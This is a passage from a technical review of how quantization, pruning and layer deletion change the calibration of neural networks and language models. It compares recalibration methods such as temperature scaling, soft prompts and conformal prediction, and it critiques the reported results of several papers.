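| 4 of 16 attention heads removed | 0.68 | 13.4 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 25% of feed-forward units removed | 1.73 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
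| 50% of weights set to zero | 0.70 | 9.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

With six layers deleted, ECE on the synthetic items fell from 39.2% to 2.8% when the temperature was fitted with labels and to 3.6% when it was fitted without them. Recalibration worked equally well with eight layers deleted. The label-free temperature stayed within 1.3 points of the labelled one for every version with up to ten deleted layers, so a developer could recalibrate such a model without collecting labels.

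Label-free recalibration did better than a perfect match with the original model, which would have copied its overconfidence and given an ECE of 5.9%. A single temperature can't match the original perfectly, and KL divergence heavily penalises confident disagreement, so the fitted temperature probably left the shortened model slightly less confident than the original. This helped only because the original was too confident.

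The labelled temperature corrects both the damage from deleting layers and the overconfidence that Laya already had, so the shortened model's ECE of 2.8% should be compared with that of an original whose confidence has also been corrected, rather than with the uncorrected original's 5.9%. Khan and Tiwari give no labelled temperature for the original, but they did apply isotonic regression to it, which fits the rising curve from confidence to accuracy described earlier. That lowered the original's ECE to 2.2%. By the earlier formula for sampling error, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 2% on 1,494 items, so the recalibrated shortened model is about as well calibrated as the recalibrated original, but not better.

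Retraining doesn't remove the need for recalibration. The four retrained students of Laya described earlier still had ECEs of at least 27%, which Khan and Tiwari reduced to between 1.8% and 2.8% with a label-free temperature.

### When a temperature is not enough

With twelve layers deleted and no retraining, ECE was still 28.4% after temperature scaling. Khan and Tiwari attribute this to the model's answers, 41% of which had already changed. Changed answers lower accuracy, but they don't by themselves keep ECE high, because temperature scaling can lower confidence too. A simpler explanation may be that both searches stopped at the smallest temperature they allowed, since the two fits gave identical results on both the synthetic items and the public questions. A still smaller temperature might then have reduced ECE further, though it would not have recovered the lost answers.

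Removing a quarter of the feed-forward units caused a different kind of error. It changed 35% of the answers, and temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 15.9% to 13.3%. Isotonic regression lowered it to 4.6%. Unlike temperature scaling, it can raise confidence in one part of the range and lower it in another. However, it also had an easier test, because Khan and Tiwari fitted it on four fifths of the items from every set and tested it on the rest, while they tested each temperature on a set left out of the fit.

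Kuang and Wong found similar limits in 2023 with their small image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling corrected the calibration of most quantized ShuffleNetV2 and GhostNet-VGG networks. It failed on the MobileOne networks with 4-bit weights, whose confidence was furthest from their accuracy before scaling. When both weights and activations had 4 bits, large gaps between confidence and accuracy remained in all three designs, on CIFAR-100 and on the tissue images. They conclude that the success of temperature scaling depends on how well the network performs in the first place.

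Low accuracy can't fully explain the remaining gaps. In a network with 100 classes, a large enough temperature lowers confidence almost to 1%, so some temperature will make average confidence match even a very poor accuracy. The gaps suggest that confidence no longer rose steadily with accuracy in these networks, so any temperature that improved the confidence estimates for some answers made them worse for others.

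### Moving to new inputs

A temperature fitted on familiar inputs may not suit new ones. On the 273 items with option names new to Laya, the version with six layers deleted had an ECE of 14.8% after temperature scaling with labels and 7.1% after scaling without labels, compared with 7.5% for the original. Deleting the layers changed none of the answers on these items, so the extra calibration error comes entirely from changes in confidence. With so few items, ECE could be around 5% by chance. The label-free result is therefore indistinguishable from the original's, but the labelled result is clearly worse.

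The labelled temperature may have failed because it corrected for overconfidence that the original model showed on familiar items but not with the new options. On familiar items, the original's average confidence was 94% and its accuracy was 88%. With the new options, both were 84%, so lowering confidence by the same amount would leave the repaired model underconfident. The label-free temperature is fitted to match the original's confidence, so it doesn't make this correction.

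On the public questions, temperature scaling often made ECE worse. With six layers deleted, ECE rose from 7.5% to 9.0% when the temperature was fitted with labels and to 11.3% when it was fitted without them. The shortened model's flat probabilities had offset the original's overconfidence on these questions, and sharpening them restored some of that overconfidence. The scaled model was still much better calibrated than the original, and with eight layers deleted, scaling lowered ECE. A developer who fits a temperature on one domain can't tell from that fit whether it will improve or worsen calibration on another.

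### Can a compressed model keep the original's temperature?

Many models already have a temperature when a developer compresses them. Laya, for example, has a separate temperature for each type of question, and its training program ends by adjusting its confidence on held-out cases. Khan and Tiwari left these temperatures in place when they compressed the model, so their unscaled results are in effect a test of how well the original temperatures work after compression.

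By that test, the old temperatures worked for 8-bit rounding, which barely changed ECE, but failed badly after six layers were removed. The extra temperatures in the table show the same pattern, ranging from 1.14 to 1.19 for rounding and from 0.02 to 1.21 for the deletions. Reusing an old temperature is therefore a reasonable guess after careful rounding but a bad one after structural pruning.

Carrying over a threshold causes the same problem. Khan and Tiwari tested a system that runs the first 20 of Laya's 28 layers. It stops there if confidence has reached a threshold and otherwise runs the rest. For each version of the system, they chose the threshold that used the fewest layers on familiar items while changing at most 1% of answers. With unscaled confidence, the system used an average of 23.0 layers, more than the 22 left after deleting six. After they fitted a temperature at layer 20,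 it used an average of 20.4 layers and changed 0.8% of answers.

A temperature can help here, even though it never changes an answer, because it can change which answers have the highest confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose one item has three options with logits of 0.3, 0 and 0, and another has twelve, one with a logit of 0.5 and the others with 0. Confidence is 40% on the first item and 13% on the second. After scaling with $T = 0.09$, it is 93% and 96%. When probabilities are very flat, confidence mostly reflects the number of options, and a low temperature makes it depend more on the margins between logits.

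The gain from recalibration was modest and depended on the design. When the system could stop at any layer from 14 to 27, fitting temperatures raised the average number of layers run from 22.8 to 26.4. Confidence at layer 20 only weakly predicted which answers would change, with an AUROC of 0.64 on familiar items, compared with 0.90 for the full model's margin. On the public questions, the recalibrated version with one exit changed no answers but saved little computation, running 26.3 layers on average.

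### More flexible corrections

Some corrections can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. Yang and colleagues applied several of these to quantized language models. An option bias adds a fitted constant to each option's logit, for example to counter a preference for option A. Vector scaling also gives each option's logit its own multiplier. Their isotonic regression can change which option ranks highest, unlike the curve that Khan and Tiwari fitted to confidence alone.

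The table gives averages for the six ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original model's probabilities, which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities.

| Correction | Accuracy | Same answer as original | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 82.5% | 0.032 |
| Temperature | 68.3% | 82.5% | 0.045 |
| Option bias | 69.9% | 81.5% | 0.033 |
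| Vector scaling | 70.3% | 77.7% | 0.052 |
| Isotonic regression | 69.9% | 77.1% | 0.056 |

Vector scaling raised accuracy by 2 points, about half of the drop caused by quantization. But it also made the models agree with their originals less often, so it did not simply restore the correct answers that quantization had changed.

The effect was stronger on the other three benchmarks, which include TruthfulQA and the test of whether a passage contains the answer. Vector scaling raised accuracy on them from 62% to 80%, compared with 65% for the original models, while agreement with the original models fell from 79% to 69%. Repairing quantization damage can't explain a gain that large. The correction must have fit something about these benchmarks that the original models didn't use, and it may not work on other questions.

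Yang and colleagues use a small example to prove that accuracy and fidelity to the original model can conflict. The original model gives two options probabilities of 55% and 45%, the quantized model gives them 45% and 55%, and the second option is correct. Moving the quantized model to 10% and 90% improves its prediction but takes it further from the original. Restoring the original's answer would make the quantized model wrong.

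Even the plain temperature increased the distance from the original, although it changed no answers. The originals were overconfident by about 8 points on the six ordinary benchmarks, so a temperature fitted to the labels would tend to move confidence away from theirs. Khan and Tiwari instead matched the original's probabilities, without using labels. Their approach therefore suits a hospital that wants to keep its old referral threshold, while fitting to the labels suits a doctor who reads the confidence directly.

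In a separate check, Yang and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each model on each benchmark. On the ordinary benchmarks, scaling took the ECE of models quantized with NF4 from 1.5 points above that of the originals to 5.0 points below. For GPTQ with WikiText as the tuning sample, ECE went from 1.5 points above to 4.8 below. The originals were not scaled, so most of the improvement probably comes from correcting overconfidence that existed before quantization. Fitting a temperature to each benchmark also shows the most that scaling could achieve, so these results overstate the improvement a developer should expect on new questions.

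For language models, recalibration is simplest when the answer is a single token. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Low-Bit Quantized LLMs for On-Device Inference*, Sparrenberg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) restricted Qwen2.5 models to a short list of answer tokens and applied a temperature-scaled softmax to their logits. They compared 2- to 8-bit versions and found 4 bits the best choice. The method avoids the randomness of sampling answers, but its probabilities match accuracy only with a temperature fitted to observed results.

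### Training a prompt

Zhong and colleagues proposed a stronger repair for quantized language models, a soft prompt. It consists of extra embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model) that are placed before the input and don't correspond to words. Their main tests used 256 of these embeddings. Training adjusts only the embeddings, not the quantized weights.

Each training example combined a question, the right answer, an answer the model had written and a label marking that answer as correct or incorrect. Training lowered the log loss on the desired output. Because the prompt can influence every layer, it can change how the model scores each answer, whereas a temperature only rescales the scores. In principle, the prompt could therefore restore lost discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

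Error was lower after training than before in 38 of 48 comparisons of the same quantized models. Half of these comparisons use the upper bound calibration error, so the Brier score is again the safer evidence, and it fell in 19 of 24 cases. Mistral improved every time, and its Brier score fell by 26% to 44%.

The prompt seems to have greatly improved the confidence that Qwen stated as a number, with the Brier score falling by 40% to 53%. It seems to have done little for the confidence that Zhong and colleagues measured by comparing the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no", where the Brier score changed by −15% to +5%. The upper bound error for this second measure rose by 40% to 53%, but that is weak evidence of harm because the Brier score changed so little.

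Zhong and colleagues also compared soft prompts with temperature scaling and isotonic regression, using quantized versions of Mistral on ARC-Challenge. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Correction | GPTQ, yes or no | GPTQ, stated | BNB, yes or no | BNB, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.261 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.248 |
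| Soft prompt | 0.181 | 0.244 | 0.176 | 0.286 |

A model that gives every answer 50% confidence has a Brier score of 0.25. Temperature scaling came within 0.001 of that score in all four cases, so it apparently moved nearly every confidence close to 50%. For a yes-or-no judgement, temperature scaling can move confidence towards or away from 50% but not across it. If a model gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 40% of the time, temperature scaling can lower that confidence only as far as 50%. A correction with an added constant, such as Platt scaling, could reach 40% and would have been a stronger baseline.

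The soft prompt clearly beat a constant 50% for yes-or-no confidence. For stated confidence, it was barely better than the constant with GPTQ and worse with BNB. These scores were still better than the same models' scores before any correction, which were between 0.30 and 0.39 based on the reported percentages.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reversing the damage done by quantization, because Zhong and colleagues report the original models' calibration only without a trained prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the upper bound error was 0.357 for the original, 0.441 for the GPTQ version and 0.216 for the GPTQ version with a soft prompt. The quantized model with the soft prompt had a lower error than the original, but the original might have improved just as much with the same training.

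That training also changed the models' answers, which temperature scaling can't do. The training data included correct answers to questions from the two benchmarks used for testing, and the accuracy of the GPTQ version of Mistral on one of them, ARC-Challenge, rose from 65% to 75%. On MMLU, which wasn't part of the training, the BNB version of Llama lost 1.9 points of accuracy overall and up to 4.9 points in individual subject groups.

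### Sets of answers instead of a single confidence

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of assurance. Instead of one answer with a confidence, the system returns a set of answers that should contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The developer takes $n$ labelled examples and gives each a score that is high when the model finds the right answer unlikely, such as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. With an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

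$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 10\%$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the system returns every option whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the system returns the correct answer.

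Shihab and colleagues stress that this argument holds for any pruned model, even a poor one, provided the developer finishes pruning before using the labelled examples to set the threshold. But pruning can change the size of the sets. The team pruned half the weights of RoBERTa, a small language model, for sorting texts into 14 topics. With a fresh threshold, coverage (the share of sets containing the right topic) stayed at 90%, but the average set grew from 1.43 topics to 2.31.

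Part of that growth reflects the score used to build the sets. Pruning lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.4%, so returning just the top topic would have been right more than 90% of the time both before and after. The larger sets reflect the change in probabilities more than the number of topics a user needs to consider.

Prediction sets that meet their coverage guarantee can still be nearly useless. With half its weights removed by Wanda, Qwen2.5-1.5B was only 31% accurate on the same topics, and its sets contained an average of 11.2 of the 14 topics. Randomly chosen sets would need an average of 12.6 topics to reach 90% coverage. The guarantee also applies only to coverage averaged over all inputs, so coverage may be much lower for a rare group.

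Using a threshold from a different version of the model can break the coverage guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models in 12 settings, combining three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and the 4-bit format NF4) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 4-bit models at a temperature of 0.5 had 90% coverage with a threshold set for that setting. With thresholds from the other 11 settings, coverage averaged 64%, and the worst threshold gave 51%. Average coverage with thresholds from other settings was higher on CommonsenseQA (83%) and a topic classification task (86%).

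These figures don't show that quantization breaks the guarantee, because only two of the other 11 settings differ in precision alone. The other nine have a different temperature. If those two had kept their 90% coverage, an average of 58% in the other nine would produce the same overall result. Temperature affects which answers pass such a threshold. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so right answers that the model ranks low still get, for example, 5% and pass the threshold. At a temperature of 0.5, the same answers may get 0.1% and fall below it.

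Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a safeguard for systems that may switch settings. The developer computes a threshold for every setting and always uses the most permissive one. This restored the target coverage in nearly all cases, but made the prediction sets larger.

### A practical order of steps

Temperature scaling won't fix a compressed model that has lost too much accuracy or whose confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, so a developer should check for both problems before recalibrating. A hospital that needs the compressed model to behave like the original should also count the answers that compression changed, because neither recalibration nor a conformal threshold will change them back.

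The next step is to finalize everything that affects the probabilities, including the weights, the prompt and the software. A temperature is worth fitting only after that, on inputs that resemble those the model will receive in use and have the same kinds of options. Without labels, the developer can match the original model's probabilities. This is also the right choice when existing thresholds must keep their meaning. With labels, the developer can aim for accurate confidence instead, starting with a single temperature and moving to a curve only if a clear pattern of errors remains and there are enough examples to fit it.

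Thresholds for referring cases to a person and for forming conformal sets should be set after the temperature, because changing the temperature changes the scores they apply to. Shihab and colleagues recommend setting conformal thresholds on labelled examples not used for any earlier choice, and resetting them after any change to the model, prompt or temperature. The final test also needs fresh examples, and it should compare the compressed model with the original after both have been recalibrated in the same way.

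## Can a model be compressed so that its confidence is preserved?

Compression can partly preserve a model's confidence, but each method tested so far has clear limits. The most direct method is to train the compressed model on the original's probabilities. In the comparison described earlier, this kept the compressed BERT's probabilities close to the original's. Another method, which takes less compute, leaves the quantizer as it is and changes only the tuning sample. Other methods aim for a compressed model that is well calibrated in its own right, rather than one that reproduces the original's confidence.

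### Choosing a tuning sample by doubt

GPTQ may do poorly on kinds of input that are missing from its tuning sample. A random sample can easily miss texts where the model is nearly tied between two options, and these are the texts where quantization is most likely to change the answer. If 1% of texts are near-ties, a random sample of 128 texts has a 28% chance of containing none.

Yang and colleagues proposed Doubt-Preserving Quantization (DPQ), which looks for near-ties on purpose. It starts with a pool of 1,024 candidates. Half are science questions, and half are passages with a question that the passage may or may not answer. The original model scores the options for each candidate, and its two highest probabilities give a doubt score:

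$$b(x) = 1 - \bigl(p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)\bigr)$$

Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt score of $1 - 0.02 = 0.98$, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The score doesn't depend on which option is right, so a model that gives 99% to a wrong option has a doubt score of only about 0.02.

The developer then chooses what share $r$ of the tuning sample should come from the candidates with the highest doubt scores. With 128 texts and $r = 75\%$, the sample includes the 96 highest-scoring candidates, each followed by the original model's top option or options. The other 32 texts are generic, taken from Wikipedia articles or random questions and answers. Finally, the developer runs ordinary GPTQ on this sample. The only extra work is scoring the pool once, and the quantized model is as small and fast as any other GPTQ model.

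### Two aims and one mixture

Yang and colleagues distinguish two things a developer may want to preserve. The first is the whole set of probabilities. Its measure is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the original's probabilities $p_0$ and the quantized model's $p_Q$:

$$R_{\text{dist}} = \text{E}\bigl[\text{JSD}(p_Q, p_0)\bigr]$$

The second is the decisions themselves, especially close ones. Here $a_0$ and $a_Q$ are the two models' answers, and the weight $w(x)$ is larger for near-ties or for questions about whether to answer at all:

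$$R_{\text{bdry}} = \text{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{a_Q(x) \neq a_0(x)\}\,w(x)\bigr]$$

If quantization changes a model's probabilities for two classes from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the model becomes less confident but its decision stays the same. If it changes them from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the probabilities barely move but the decision changes.

They argue that no single tuning mixture suits both aims. Suppose near-ties make up a share $\theta$ of the inputs that matter to the developer and a share $r$ of the tuning mixture. If near-ties and generic texts don't overlap, then for any loss between 0 and 1, the average loss on the inputs that matter differs from the average loss on the tuning mixture by at most $|\theta - r|$. This bound is smallest when $r = \theta$, so two uses with different values of $\theta$ call for different mixtures.

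The bound is correct, but it proves much less than that conclusion suggests. Let $e_b$ be the quantized model's average loss on near-ties and $e_a$ its average loss on generic inputs. The exact difference is

$$\bigl[\theta e_b + (1-\theta)e_a\bigr] - \bigl[r e_b + (1-r)e_a\bigr] = (\theta - r)(e_b - e_a)$$

Setting $r = \theta$ makes this difference zero, but it doesn't make the loss small. Suppose training on a sample with 25% near-ties leads to a loss of 0.20 on near-ties and 0.04 on generic inputs, while a sample with 75% near-ties leads to 0.10 and 0.04. For a use with 25% near-ties, the average loss is 0.08 with the 25% sample and 0.055 with the 75% sample. The 75% sample is better for both uses. The uses conflict only if adding near-ties to the sample makes the model worse on generic inputs, and the bound doesn't show that it does.

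The bound is also loose. The average divergences in these experiments are between 0.01 and 0.04, while the bound allows a difference of 0.25 for a mismatch of 25 percentage points. Yang and colleagues call the argument a design principle, not a way to predict the best mixture, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Results over eight models

DPQ was tested on the same eight language models as before. In the first test, the model decided whether a passage contained the answer to a question. The second test used the six ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how often the 4-bit models gave the same answer as their originals, with a dash where there is no published figure.

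| Tuning sample | Is the question answerable? | Ordinary multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 74.5% | – |
| Random questions and answers | 82.7% | – |
| DPQ, no doubtful texts | 81.0% | – |
| DPQ, half doubtful | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| DPQ, three quarters doubtful | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| DPQ, only doubtful | 80.8% | – |
| Questions with the least doubt | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| None (NF4 format) | – | 86.4% |

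On answerability, the mixture with three quarters doubtful texts raised agreement by 10.5 points over Wikipedia text and lowered the average divergence from 0.039 to 0.016. Random questions and answers alone raised agreement by 8.2 points, so most of the gain seems to come from using questions instead of articles. Selecting for doubt added only about 2 points.

Those last 2 points are uncertain. With half the texts doubtful, samples of 64, 128 and 256 texts gave agreement of 82.5%, 81.4% and 82.4%, so differences of about a point can appear without a clear pattern. As the share of doubtful texts increases, agreement is almost flat from none to half, jumps at three quarters and falls back when all the texts are doubtful. Yang and colleagues conclude that generic texts stabilise the sample, which is plausible, but they used only one tuning sample per model for each mixture. Singh's experiments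 with five tuning samples, described earlier, showed how much the choice of sample alone can change the results.

Llama-3.2-1B strongly affects the averages. Without it, agreement for the three-quarters mixture is 93.6%, so Llama-3.2-1B must have agreed with its original on only about 24% of questions. For the other seven models, the next-best result was 93.3%, from a different DPQ variant, which is too close to tell which is better. The mixture's advantage over Wikipedia text is clearer. Even if Llama-3.2-1B never agreed with its original after tuning on Wikipedia text, the other seven models averaged at most 85.1%, so the mixture improved their agreement by at least 8 points.

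On ordinary multiple choice, the same mixture did worse. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on six measures of fidelity, and the mixture's average rank was 11.9, compared with 9.0 for the best method. That method also picks uncertain examples, but only by the probability of the top option. The mixture's weaker result here supports the claim that the best sample depends on the use. However, the least uncertain questions did about as well as the best selections of uncertain ones, so uncertainty doesn't seem to be what matters on these benchmarks. The choice of quantizer can matter more than the choice of tuning texts, since NF4 agreed with the original models more often than any of the listed GPTQ versions did.

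### Preserving the original's overconfidence

DPQ is designed to match the original models, so even a perfect result would keep their overconfidence, which was about 8 points on ordinary multiple choice and 15 points on the other three benchmarks. Judging by the averages for the three-quarters mixture, overconfidence was almost unchanged, at about 9 and 15 points.

DPQ also didn't preserve ECE better than simpler samples did. ECE was worse than the original model's in 62.5% of model-benchmark combinations with the three-quarters mixture, and in 61.1% with random questions and answers. After Yang and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each combination, the choice of tuning sample changed average ECE by at most about one point. DPQ is therefore more useful for preventing flipped decisions, which changing the temperature can't reverse, than for correcting confidence.

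With AWQ, another quantizer that uses a tuning sample, the three-quarters mixture improved fidelity on answerability but worsened calibration. Agreement with the originals rose slightly, from 84.8% with Wikipedia text to 85.5%, but ECE also rose, from 21.2% to 25.0%. On TruthfulQA, Wikipedia text was better on both measures. A developer can't assume that a mixture chosen for GPTQ will work with a different quantizer.

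### Choosing which weights to prune

Shihab and colleagues apply a related idea to pruning. Their method, Calibration-Preserving Pruning, keeps an ordinary pruner such as Wanda but adds a second measure of each weight's importance. It uses labelled examples and the same kind of score $s$ as conformal prediction, such as $-\log p$ for the right answer. Setting a weight $\theta_j$ to zero changes this score by roughly $-\theta_j$ times the score's gradient, so the added measure is

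$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_j\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2$$

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 on every example has an importance of 0.01. A weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 4 has an importance of 0.04, so pruning by this measure would remove the larger weight first. Each example's effect is squared before averaging because a weight may raise the right answer's probability on some inputs and lower it on others. Without squaring, these effects would cancel and the weight would look unimportant.

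This method protects only the probability of the correct answer, while DPQ protects all of the original model's probabilities. It also estimates the effect of removing each weight separately, and these estimates are accurate only for small changes. Removing half the weights at once is a large change, so the combined effect may differ a lot from the sum of the estimates.

### Training a sparse network with random masks

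A network that is sparse from the start has no original whose confidence it could match, so the goal has to be calibration. Lei and colleagues designed a training method for such networks called CigL (Calibrated Rigged Lottery). It uses two masks, which are lists of the weights that are switched on.

The first mask determines which weights the finished network will have. Training updates this mask as in RigL, then fixes it near the end. The second mask is random, changes at every training step, and switches off a small share of the active weights, such as 10%. In a network with 95% sparsity, this leaves about 4.5% of all weights active during that step. Training therefore explores directions it otherwise wouldn't, which may help it escape a poor solution.

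Near the end of training, CigL saves the weights and the random mask after each epoch. It applies each mask $Z^{(s)}$ to its weights $W^{(s)}$ and averages the $S$ results into one network:

$$W = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} Z^{(s)} \odot W^{(s)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its 0 or 1 in the mask.

The argument for better calibration is Bayesian. Many different sets of weights fit the training images about equally well, and their predictions differ most on images about which the training data provide little information. Suppose three such networks give "cat" 99%, 90% and 50%. Averaging their predictions gives about 80%, so the disagreement brings the combined confidence below that of the most certain network. Lei and colleagues prove that, under certain approximations, CigL's training goal has the same form as fitting a distribution over possible weights.

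But CigL averages weights, not predictions, and produces a single network that no longer shows any disagreement. In the simplest case, where only the last layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits. With two options, the three networks have logit margins of 4.6, 2.2 and 0. The average margin of 2.3 gives a confidence of 91%, while averaging the predictions would give 80%. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their average keeps only the mean of the distribution and not its spread, which they accept because sparse training aims to produce one small network.

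The table compares CigL, RigL, and RigL with Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with different random masks and averages the predictions, so it keeps the spread but takes more computation. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE, in percent, for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

| Sparsity | RigL | RigL with Monte Carlo dropout | CigL |
|---|---|---|---|
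| 80% | 94.0 / 4.2 | 93.4 / 3.2 | 94.8 / 3.6 |
| 90% | 93.8 / 4.4 | 93.7 / 2.0 | 94.6 / 3.6 |
| 95% | 93.2 / 5.0 | 92.9 / 1.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| 99% | 91.3 / 5.7 | 89.8 / 5.3 | 92.4 / 3.0 |

CigL improved both accuracy and ECE at every sparsity level. It reduced ECE the most, by 47.8%, at 99% sparsity. At 95%, which is more useful in practice, it reduced ECE by 24%.

Up to 95% sparsity, most of this gain seems to come from higher accuracy, not lower confidence. If the networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which at 95% sparsity was about 98% with both RigL and CigL. Confidence clearly fell only at 99% sparsity, from about 97% with RigL to 95% with CigL. On CIFAR-100 at 95% sparsity, accuracy rose by 3.8 points and ECE fell by 3.4, so confidence probably didn't fall there either. Averaging weights therefore mostly didn't lower confidence. Averaging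 predictions with Monte Carlo dropout did, as the Bayesian argument implies, and average confidence at 95% sparsity was at most 94%.

Monte Carlo dropout was less reliable in very sparse networks. At 99% sparsity, it raised the ECE of the smaller Wide-ResNet from 1.5% to 15.0%, while CigL lowered it to 1.0%.

The random masks seem to be necessary. When Lei and colleagues averaged the Wide-ResNet's weights without them, ECE was 0.2 to 1.5 points higher than with RigL. With the masks, it was 0.5 to 1.4 points lower. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 showed a similar but less consistent pattern. Another of their tables gives different reductions for ResNet-50, but these are identical to the figures for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, so they are probably a copying error.

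### Does BayesQ preserve calibration?

*BayesQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty about the weights to decide how to quantize a trained network. It treats each trained weight as the centre of a normal distribution, which is narrow if a small change in the weight would raise the loss sharply and wide otherwise. It then estimates the expected rounding error in each block of weights at each number of bits. Every block starts with few bits, and BayesQ repeatedly adds a bit to the block where it would reduce the expected error most, until the network reaches the size limit. An optional last step adjusts the quantization scales so that the quantized network's predictions match the average prediction of several networks drawn from these distributions.

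The appendix reports that BayesQ had lower ECE than GPTQ at an average of 3 bits per weight. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ECE was 3.5% with GPTQ, 2.6% with BayesQ and 2.2% with BayesQ after 500 steps of the optional training. For BERT, the figures were 2.1%, 1.6% and 1.3%. The text calls these results an "expected outcome" but presents them as measurements. The same sentence says that the team observed them, and the table's caption describes them as averages over three runs.

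Other figures in the same paper make these results hard to trust. The first table gives GPTQ an ECE of 2.1% for BERT at 3 bits, but a second table gives 4.6% with the same accuracy. BayesQ's ECE rises from 1.6% in the first table to 3.9% in the second. Both tables use 15 groups, and small differences in where the groups begin are unlikely to explain such a gap. The accuracies also conflict, since BERT's average score with GPTQ at 3 bits is 79.1 in the main results, but its scores for the individual tasks average 84.2.

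As described, BayesQ rounds the difference between each weight and the centre of its distribution, then adds the centre back. But the centre is the trained weight itself, so the difference is zero, and recovering the weight would require storing it at full precision. The actual program must do something that the formulas don't show.

Even if the ECE figures are right, they can't show that BayesQ preserves calibration, because Lamaakal and colleagues don't report the ECE of either original network. An ECE of 2.6% after quantization could be better or worse than the original network's.
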